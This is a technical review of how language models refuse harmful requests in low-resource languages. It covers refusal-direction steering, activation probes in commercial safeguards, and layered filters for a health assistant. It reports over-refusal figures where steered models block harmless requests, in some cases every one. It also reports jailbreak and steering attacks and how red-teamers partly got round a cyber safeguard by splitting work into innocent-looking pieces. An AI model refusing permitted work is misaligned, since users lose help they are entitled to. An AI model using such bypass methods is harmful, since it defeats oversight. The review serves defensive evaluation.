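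Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found evidence of such a shift. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and calculated a single direction from ten high-resource ones. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Yet in most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

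Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, and the models needed stronger steering to reach their highest refusal rates in those languages. This helps explain the puzzle in PolyRefuse, because the silhouette score measures how far apart the two groups are, not whether the harmful group scores high enough to trigger a refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan found that around layer 11 of Sarvam-30B, the direction that marks a request as harmful was almost the same in English and the Indian languages they tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Steering activations along this direction in the earlier layers changed whether the model refused. The change that produces the words of the refusal happens in later layers and points in an unrelated direction, so a model can represent a Tamil request as harmful and still answer it.

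### Evidence against a shared direction

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests and then rewrote them with local details. The researchers measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in each language:

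share retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

If harmful English requests score 10 points higher than harmless ones on the English direction, a share of 27% means that the gap in the other language is 2.7 points. A negative share means that the harmful requests score lower than the harmless ones. These are the results for the translated requests at layer 16:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
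|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |

The local details made little difference to these figures. Swahili in Llama was the only case where more than a tenth of the English gap remained.

A small share alone would not contradict Aziz and colleagues' results, because even a narrow gap can separate two groups if scores vary little within each group. The negative shares are harder to reconcile with those results. Both studies covered Amharic in Llama and Qwen models, but only Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored higher there.

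The difference may come from the methods. Oppong and colleagues used an English direction and the same layer in every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer with the greatest effect on refusals, which was layer 10 in Llama. The requests also differed. Aziz and colleagues' study is more informative for a developer considering steering because it checked whether adding the direction changed the models' answers, whereas Oppong and colleagues measured only activations. But the disagreement is a good reason to check the scores in each language before steering.

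*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) also supports taking the direction from English or another language in which the model already refuses well. It found that directions from languages with strong or partial refusals transferred widely, but those from languages in which the model rarely refused did not reliably change refusals in any language. It also found that how closely two directions line up is a poor guide to whether steering will work, so the near-parallel directions in PolyRefuse are not enough to show that an English vector will repair refusals in Hausa.

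### Steering with an English direction in African languages

Faruna's method, Latent Space Refusal Anchoring, gives a larger push to requests with lower scores. It sets a minimum score α and raises every request below it to that level:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · r̂) × r̂

With a minimum of 5, a request that scores 2 gets a push of 3, and one that already scores 6 gets none. This avoids unnecessarily pushing requests that the model would have refused anyway. But a harmless request that scores 1.5 also ends up at 5, so the formula removes any difference in score between harmful and harmless requests that start below the minimum. The model can then distinguish them only by other features of their activations.

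Faruna calculated the direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests and tested it in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Arabic and Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen 2.5 7B refused as the minimum score rose. The rates for harmful requests are the published starting rates plus the published gains.

| Minimum score | Hausa, harmful | Hausa, harmless | Yoruba, harmful | Yoruba, harmless | Igala, harmful | Igala, harmless |
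|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 30 | 26% | 12% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| 50 | 45% | 34% | 17% | 10% | 29% | 6% |
| 70 | 55% | 50% | 36% | 24% | 51% | 6% |

In Hausa, the strongest setting blocked half of the harmless requests and barely more than half of the harmful ones, so a shop could not use it. Results were much better in Igala, although its 6% over-refusal rate is only 3 of 50 harmless requests. The paper's summary says that over-refusal on Qwen stayed below 8%, which is true of Igala but not of Hausa or Yoruba. With the method applied, Llama 3 8B refused every harmless request in four of the six languages and nearly all in the other two.

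The most impressive gains were on Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusal rate rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. However, Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless requests, so the model may have refused almost everything. Steering also shifted its token probabilities by more than the study's limit of 2.5 in Yoruba (3.5) and Igala (2.6).

Faruna read 128 answers and found that when models with 7 or 8 billion parameters refused, they mostly said they were unsure of the language. Such answers withhold harmful help, but a customer asking about delivery times would get them just as often. At 70 billion parameters, 92% of the Yoruba refusals and 84% of the Igala ones were genuine. Only one person graded these answers.

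A variant for Llama 3 8B replaces the average difference with a single feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. The variant changed the model's output much less than the original method did, but it also raised refusals of harmful requests in Hausa by less, 53 points compared with 82. The paper infers from the small change in output that over-refusal was low, but it did not count refused harmless requests. The original method's figures for this model also need checking, because the published starting rate and gain add up to more than 100% in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Arabic.

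Steering made refusals in Arabic rarer. On Qwen, they fell from 11% of harmful requests to 1%, and Faruna warns against using the method in Arabic without a direction calculated from Arabic requests. The drop is surprising because the English direction clearly affected Arabic refusals in PolyRefuse. The choice of layer may partly explain the drop. Faruna steered Qwen at layer 26, while Aziz and colleagues found that layer 15 had the most influence on refusals in the same model.

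### Conditional steering

Steering only the requests that look harmful can avoid blocking harmless ones. In the invented Yoruba example, a classifier could pick out requests that score above 1.75 on the refusal direction, and steering could add 3 to their scores. A typical harmful request would rise from 2 to 5, and a typical harmless one would stay at 1.5. The classifier can also use other features of the activations, so it may separate requests with almost the same score.

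Earlier versions of conditional steering compare a request's activations with those of known harmful requests and add the vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, argue that such hand-picked thresholds are unreliable. Their alternative calculates a different vector for each request:

h′ = h + λ × Δh

λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix with two jobs. For harmless requests, Δh should be close to zero. For harmful ones, it should be close to the refusal direction r.

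A small example shows how one matrix can leave harmless requests unchanged and add the refusal vector r to harmful ones. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the second is always zero for harmless requests, as in (3, 0) and (5, 0). A typical harmful request is (4, 2). A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies r by half the second adds nothing to the harmless requests and exactly r to the harmful one. In a real model, the method finds the directions in which the activations of harmless requests vary least, makes the matrix respond only to these, and then fits it so that harmful requests produce r.

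Sheng and colleagues tested this on seven types of jailbreak attack, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the average share of attacks that each model resisted:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% | 21% | 25% |
| CAST, which uses a threshold | 81% | 67% | 73% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Same vector for every request | 100% | 100% | 99% |

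The last row looks best only because the table leaves out harmless requests, which that method also pushes towards refusal. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer largely preserved the models' usefulness. The attacks all started from an English collection of harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about Hausa. The matrix protects only harmless requests that resemble those used to build it. If those were all in English, AlphaSteer could still push an ordinary question in Hausa strongly towards refusal, so a developer would have to include harmless requests in every language its customers use.

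Aziz and colleagues built a conditional method specifically for low-resource languages:

1. Calculate a refusal direction in each of the ten high-resource languages, and find ten combined directions that capture most of what they have in common.
2. Train a small classifier on the requests' scores along these ten directions.
3. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language to the training data, and set the classifier's threshold.
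4. When a request arrives, add the shared direction if the classifier labels the request harmful. If not, remove whatever part of the activation lies along that direction, which makes a needless refusal less likely.

The steering strength is the 75th-percentile score for harmful requests minus the 25th-percentile score for harmless ones, both measured in the high-resource languages. So every target language uses the same strength, and only the classifier changes.

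Across three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. CAST, using the same data, refused 51.9% of the harmful requests and 18.3% of the harmless ones. The next table shows refusal rates before and after steering with the new method in three of the languages:

| Language and requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
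|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, harmful | 38.6% → 53.7% | 22.9% → 56.6% | 86.2% → 96.7% |
| Swahili, harmless | 0.8% → 1.4% | 9.0% → 10.4% | 1.0% → 3.6% |
| Amharic, harmful | 9.8% → 32.3% | 4.4% → 32.2% | 72.7% → 91.6% |
| Amharic, harmless | 7.0% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 10.4% | 14.4% → 16.4% |
| Yoruba, harmful | 20.8% → 32.7% | 43.5% → 87.2% | 66.6% → 90.4% |
| Yoruba, harmless | 9.8% → 9.2% | 39.8% → 48.6% | 30.4% → 25.6% |

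The improvement is uneven. After steering, Llama still failed to refuse two thirds of the harmful requests in Yoruba and Amharic. Qwen refused most harmful requests in Yoruba, but also nearly half of the harmless ones. Much of this over-refusal predated steering, since Qwen had already refused 40% of the harmless requests.

These refusal rates do not match the earlier PolyRefuse figures. Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests without steering, but in the original study it helped with 56.6%, so it could have refused at most 43.4%. Both studies used 572 requests. Much of the gap probably comes from the different judges. The original study graded English translations with WildGuard, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than the reverse. The comparison before and after steering is therefore more trustworthy than any single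 rate in the table.

The 64 examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without steering, Llama's refusal rate was 26.6 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Steering without the examples made Llama less selective, shrinking this gap to 19.0 points, while steering with them widened it to 41.5. Qwen and Gemma improved considerably even without the examples.

Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, 94% got through because the classifier labelled them harmless, so better examples could help. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had caught 68% and the method had added the vector, so a better classifier would not fix those failures.

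Conditional steering added between 0.7% and 2.2% to the time the models took to answer and barely changed their scores on a multilingual knowledge test. Aziz and colleagues describe their interventions as a way to diagnose failures rather than a safeguard for closed models, because the interventions require access to activations. The developer of a closed model has that access, but the experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

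### Several directions, similar effects

Refusal may involve more than one direction in a model's activations. Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, declining to give professional advice and declining because the request is incomplete. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

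They then steered along each direction in turn, using 100 requests that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones. All 11 directions had much the same effect. As the steering strength increased, the model refused more of both kinds of request, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, for example from a statement of policy to a request for more information.

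This means a developer probably can't solve over-refusal just by looking for a better direction. It also gives testers a reason to read the refusals as well as count them. A Swahili-speaking customer who asks something harmless is better off getting a polite request for more details than a warning about crime, but a refusal test would count both the same way.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a developer needs to control refusals. For harmful requests, one was enough in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and adding more helped little. But when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, even five directions together did not reliably control whether it refused a harmless question.

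A shop's assistant should refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas, and its system prompt might also tell it to decline questions about other companies' products. A direction calculated from harmful requests is suited to the first kind of refusal, but it can't be relied on to enforce the rule about other companies' products.

### Steering for other purposes

Developers also steer models to change their personality or style, and this can weaken refusals by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors meant for other behaviours consistently changed how often jailbreak attacks succeeded. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the damage and tried to repair it. They steered models towards three traits: willingness to accept correction, interest in power, and self-awareness.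 The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the traits and seven test conditions, six of which used jailbreak attacks:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The damage was much smaller for plain harmful requests, where the success rate rose by 0.6 points for the smaller Qwen model, 1.4 for the larger one and 8.0 for Llama. A developer that tested only plain requests could easily miss the problem in the Qwen models.

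Repairing the vector by removing the part that lies along the refusal direction helped only a little, and the success rate for the smaller Qwen model was still 33.6%. Li and Kasneci instead trained a new direction to remove. The training rewarded restored refusals and penalised both weaker control over the intended trait and new refusals of harmless requests. The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect, and over-refusal on XSTest rose by at most about four points.

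The simple repair had only a weak effect, which suggests that refusals depend on more than the standard direction. This is consistent with the finding that one direction is enough to control refusals, because other factors can still affect them. A developer that steers its model for any reason should rerun its refusal test, and should include the low-resource languages because these experiments did not compare languages.

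### Can a prompt replace steering?

The deployer of a closed model cannot steer it but can write a system prompt, so it matters whether a prompt could have the same effect as steering. Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt. Their proof covers vectors calculated by subtracting averages, which is how the refusal direction is calculated. It builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations. Even if someone designed a vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, the steered activations would almost surely differ from that prompt's at the next token.

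The search for a matching prompt used three small models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. The procedure could recover a prompt exactly from the activations that prompt had produced, but when given steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. The closest candidate was usually the original prompt, which produced the original, unsteered answer.

Different activations can still lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues tested increasingly long prompts designed to get past refusals. As the prompts became more effective, the model's behaviour became more similar to that of the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

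They also compared steering away from refusal with a simple text-only attack. On Llama 3 8B, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time on their own, 93% with the text attack and 99% with steering. On a version of the same model specially trained to resist such attacks, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still did in 91% of cases.

The proof also does not cover prompts whose activations come very close to the steered ones without matching them. Providers often round a model's numbers to save memory, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic and does not extend to rounded models. A test with heavily rounded weights did give the same result as the other tests.

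A system prompt might therefore produce the same refusals as steering, even though it cannot recreate the same internal state. The steering experiments in low-resource languages do not show how well prompting would work. Faruna compared steering only with the unsteered model and left prompting and translation for later work, while Aziz and colleagues compared their method with other ways of steering. Someone with an open-weight model could make this comparison by running the same harmful and harmless Hausa requests three times, once with steering, once with a carefully written system prompt and once with translation into English.

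## Activation probes run by developers of closed models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use activation probes to protect the models they sell. These probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Customers can't run a probe on a closed model, but the developer's probes screen customers' traffic. A false alarm does harm only if other software acts on it.

### How a linear probe works

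The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For the activation hₜ at token t,

sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The list of weights w and the constant b come from training on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and σ is the same function as in the earlier formulas. A single high probability is weak evidence, so the probe averages each new one with what came before:

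mₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × mₜ₋₁

The average starts at m₀ = 0. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues score a whole text by the highest value m reaches in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A plain average over all tokens worked worse on long texts, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on an average that includes thousands of harmless tokens.

For activations of just two numbers, suppose w is (2, −1) and b is −1:

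| Token | Activation | w · h + b | Probability, s | Smoothed score, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the probe raises an alarm at the third token. If the third activation had gone back to (0.5, 2), the smoothed score would have fallen to 0.32 and the probe would not have raised an alarm.

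### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a version that adds a linear probe. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't protect against most of the harms in a general refusal test.

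The probe reads the activations of every layer and smooths the weighted sums before converting them into probabilities. Each training exchange has only one label, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Training therefore gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed sums. A token with a smoothed sum of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a sum of −2, so a harmless opening has little influence.

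Once trained, the system handles each exchange like this:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes through.
3. If it passes the threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer.
4. The software combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

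For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give a combined score of 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15. If the limit were 0, the answer would go through even though the probe flagged it.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment. In such a deployment, classifiers normally record verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

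The paper compares four systems. The vulnerabilities in the table are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computation, compared with the oldest system | Vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
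| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The roughly fortyfold saving in compute is relative to the second system, which used the most of the four. Some of it comes from a newer classifier that needed about a third as much compute. The eightfold saving over the third system is a better measure of what the probe contributes. A probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. On Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

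To test robustness, Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions. A language model graded the answers, which had to be at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

The evidence that the probe also makes the system harder to break is weaker than the evidence for the savings. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Compared with the third system, a result this good would happen by chance about half the time.

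A test on some 7,000 recorded exchanges gives another reason to combine the probe with a classifier. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two combined did clearly better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But the researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges they tested on, so the result may be somewhat inflated. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

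### The cyber safeguard on Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic uses the same design to stop people using Claude Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The fallback also means a false alarm does less harm, since a customer with a legitimate question may still get a useful answer.

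Outside testers looked for ways around the safeguard. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information for 2 of 200 queries that were either harmful or dual-use (able to serve attackers or defenders). Anthropic expects people to still find some ways around the safeguard.

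A company might offer IT support in Swahili through an assistant built on Fable 5.1. When the safeguard triggers, the company's software receives the refusal marker or, if it has requested a fallback, an answer that includes the other model's name. It doesn't receive the probe's score, so the company can't tell whether the request was a borderline case.

The company also can't lower the probe's threshold for Swahili or add Swahili examples to the probe's training data, as it could with its own guard model. It can choose another model, such as Opus 5, whose safeguards block less legitimate cyber work, or apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted organisations access with looser cyber safeguards. Neither option would correct a weakness that affects only Swahili.

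### Google and OpenAI

Google's published system lets the probe decide more cases by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse. The probe allows low-scoring requests and flags high-scoring ones, and a language model decides only the cases in between. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

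Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A new design that uses the highest-scoring tokens, rather than an average, did better on long prompts. But the methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The classifiers cover sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A deployer might therefore notice only a short delay when a classifier raises a false alarm.

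OpenAI also has probes for a different problem, which is misbehaviour by models it uses internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the system that monitors this use. Good results from these probes would be little evidence of whether a model refuses a harmful request in Hausa.

### One threshold, different error rates

Reflection AI, another developer, has published detailed error rates for a probe on its model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained the probe on over a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which the model uses software tools (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe is nonlinear and uses a small network that retains information from earlier in the conversation, which helps it find where the harm occurs.

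The researchers set its thresholds so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On test sessions from four sources, the same thresholds gave these results:

| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data supplier | 98.1% | 9.6% |
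| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points, but the deployment data clearly produced more false alarms than the artificial attacks. A threshold set mostly on English could similarly produce more false alarms in Swahili. Alfano and colleagues do not give error rates by language.

### What is known about other languages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains no results for individual languages. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's refusals in seven languages with the real-time probes switched off, and doesn't split its cyber safeguard results by language. Google's main test sets cover long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, but none is defined by language. These publications therefore give deployers no detection or false-alarm rates for the probes in Hausa, Swahili or even French.

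The overall flag rate of 0.05% doesn't show whether wrong refusals are more common in some languages. If Hausa made up 0.1% of traffic, wrongly refusing 2% of harmless Hausa requests would add only 0.002 percentage points to that rate.

Anthropic probably trained its probes on text in several languages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues started from an early version of the constitutional classifiers' training data, which included prompts converted into "diverse languages", but they don't name the languages. If the harmful examples were translated more often than the harmless ones, the probe could learn to treat an unusual language as a sign of harm.

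Steering experiments on open-weight models suggest that a probe could work well across languages, since Aziz and colleagues, and Kompella and Mahajan, found directions that mark harm in several languages at once. A probe may also have an advantage over a small guard model because it uses the protected model's own representation of the text. If that model represents a Hausa request well enough to answer it, its activations contain much of the information a classifier needs.

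The same research also found that harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so a probe could rank requests correctly and still miss the harmful ones. In the two-number example, suppose a harmful Hausa passage produced the activation (1, 1) at every token. Each probability would be 0.5, and the smoothed score could never reach the threshold of 0.6. A lower threshold for Hausa would fix this only if the model separates harmful from harmless requests in Hausa, which Oppong and colleagues' results put in doubt.

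All of these studies used general harmful requests rather than questions about weapons or hacking. Cyber probes might transfer better across languages because code, commands and program names look much the same in a Swahili message as in an English one. A question written entirely in Amharic about growing a dangerous microbe contains fewer such clues.

Probes that companies use for other purposes offer a little more evidence. The retailer Rakuten uses a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire to find personal data in English and Japanese text, according to notes for the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The notes give no error rates, and finding personal data such as a phone number is easier than recognising a harmful request.

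A weak probe would also limit the classifier behind it. Suppose the probe forwards 95% of harmful exchanges in English and 60% in Hausa, and the classifier catches 95% of those it receives. The system would then catch about 90% in English and 57% in Hausa. Even a perfect classifier could raise the Hausa figure only to 60%, because it would not receive the rest.

### Tests that would fill the gap

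A developer could get the missing figures by running a matched set of harmful and harmless exchanges in each language and recording each exchange's probe score, whether it reached the separate classifier, and the final decision. Comparing the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges within each language would show whether the probe needs a different threshold or better training examples. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless exchanges in each language, with no refusals. The developer could also split its existing traffic figures by language without sending new test requests.

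An outsider can test only the whole safeguard, but can compare its behavior across languages using one request that Fable 5.1's rules allow and one that they block. Anthropic allows users to look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which people can't easily read. A tester could write practice programs, ask about both forms in English and Swahili, and count the blocks. Fewer blocks in Swahili than in English would suggest missed cases if the programs were compiled, and more blocks in Swahili would suggest false alarms if the requests were about source code. The tester should switch off the fallback and start a new conversation for each request. The tester would also be wise to tell Anthropic beforehand, since the requests could look like an attack.

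This test can't distinguish a probe that missed a request from a classifier that cleared it, but researchers can study the probe separately on an open-weight model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free software library that runs probes while a model generates text and can stop an answer before the next token. A useful experiment would train one probe on English alone and another on English plus a few hundred Hausa examples, then compare both with a multilingual guard model on the same Hausa exchanges. If the added examples closed most of the gap between the English-only probe and the guard model, a developer could improve its probe without retraining the model it protects.

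## Combining safeguards and retesting after changes

Suppose a public health service wants an assistant that answers questions in English, Hindi and Yoruba. The assistant should refuse to explain how to poison someone with a medicine, but answer a parent who asks which medicines to lock away. It should also send anyone who describes an emergency to a person who can help. The service first builds the assistant on a closed model and later rebuilds it on an open-weight one. After the change, the service can choose from more safeguards but is also responsible for more of the failures.

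### Building on a closed model

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a real assistant of this kind, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in India on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. Its software first checks each message for danger signs, such as heavy bleeding. If it finds one, it sends an answer that experts wrote in advance. Other messages go to a closed model, which answers from vetted medical guidelines. A further check can replace that answer with a referral to care.

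The researchers tested 150 messages per language, of which 90 called for a referral. The assistant referred 91.1% of these in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. The gap between English and Assamese is only five messages, so chance could explain it. The assistant also referred 13.3% of the messages that did not need a referral. The check that runs before the model made only 103 of the 263 referrals across the three languages, so on its own it would have missed most of the 270 messages that needed one.

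At first the expert answers existed only in English, even for users who wrote in Hindi or Assamese. The model also changed, from GPT-4-Turbo in the tests to Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch. Because most referrals came after the model had written its answer, the published rates may not hold for the launched version.

The health service could make its decisions in this order:

1. Clinicians and native speakers decide which requests the assistant should answer, refuse or send to a person. They write the fixed answers in all three languages.
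2. The service tests several closed models in each language before adding any safeguards of its own.
3. It writes a system prompt for the best model and repeats the test.
4. If Yoruba still fails, it tries a filter, translation or both, and keeps what works on Yoruba messages.
5. It arranges for people to take over, and checks that somebody who speaks Yoruba will answer.
6. It tests the whole product and decides about each language separately.

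The last test should include whole conversations. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots with simulated users. One chatbot correctly told a user who was 32 weeks pregnant to seek care because her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements, it dropped the advice and told her this could be normal. The service's software should therefore keep a referral open until a person closes it, whatever the model writes next.

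### Rebuilding on an open-weight model

The service can now also train the model, steer it and run a probe on it. The order matters more because training and compression change the activations that steering and probes use:

1. Choose a model that already writes useful Yoruba, since refusal training teaches little of the language itself.
2. Give it refusal training in all three languages.
3. Compress it, if the service's hardware requires this.
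4. Calculate any steering vector and train any probe on the compressed model.
5. Write the system prompt and set the filter's threshold for each language.
6. Test the whole product.

The service doesn't need every safeguard on the list. If training and a filter bring Yoruba within its limits, it can leave out steering, which often makes a model refuse more harmless questions.

### Who acts when Yoruba fails

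| Problem in Yoruba | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses harmful requests | The service changes the filter or its threshold | The service does the same |
| The model gives harmful help despite the system prompt | The developer has to retrain it. The service can switch models | The service trains or steers it |
| The developer's classifier blocks harmless questions | The developer has to correct it. The service can offer another model or a person | The service has no such classifier unless it adds one |
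| The model misunderstands ordinary questions | The service tries translation or another model | The service does the same, or trains the model on much more Yoruba text |
| Nobody answers a referral | The service finds staff | The service finds staff |

When only the developer can fix a problem, the service should send the developer the failing requests with English translations. The service can't control when a fix will arrive, so it also has to decide what Yoruba speakers get in the meantime.

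The service should withhold the model's Yoruba answers if they still exceed its limits after it has tried the available fixes, or if it has no native speakers to grade them and so cannot know whether they are safe. People can still type in Yoruba after it is removed from the menu, so the software has to recognise the language and reply with a message, written by a native speaker, that includes a number to call.

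If a service withholds answers, some people will go without information or ask a general chatbot instead. A middle course is to offer fixed Yoruba answers to common questions and refer all other questions to a person. Indian health organisations interviewed for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) wanted chatbots to involve experts and direct users to nearby care, so referral can be part of a good service as well as a fallback.

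### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 5% × 20% = 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the filter misses every request the model fails to refuse, 5% get through, the same as without the filter.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, then

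share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the model fails on 5% of requests and the filter misses 20%, a correlation of 0.2 between these failures means that both safeguards fail on 2.7% of requests. At a correlation of only 0.46, that rate reaches its maximum of 5%, because the filter misses far more requests than the model fails on. The filter can therefore add nothing even when the correlation is well below 1.

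Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together on 560 AI agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Pairing one of these judges with fixed rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

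Judges from different companies failed on the same cases about as often as judges from the same company, so buying a filter from another supplier may not help much. Fixed rules missed 53% of a set of cases they were not written for. A health service could still have native speakers write rules for the most dangerous Yoruba requests, with and without tone marks, as a cheap addition to a language-model filter.

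One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. For the health service, a referral in Yoruba should count as caught only if someone who speaks Yoruba answers it.

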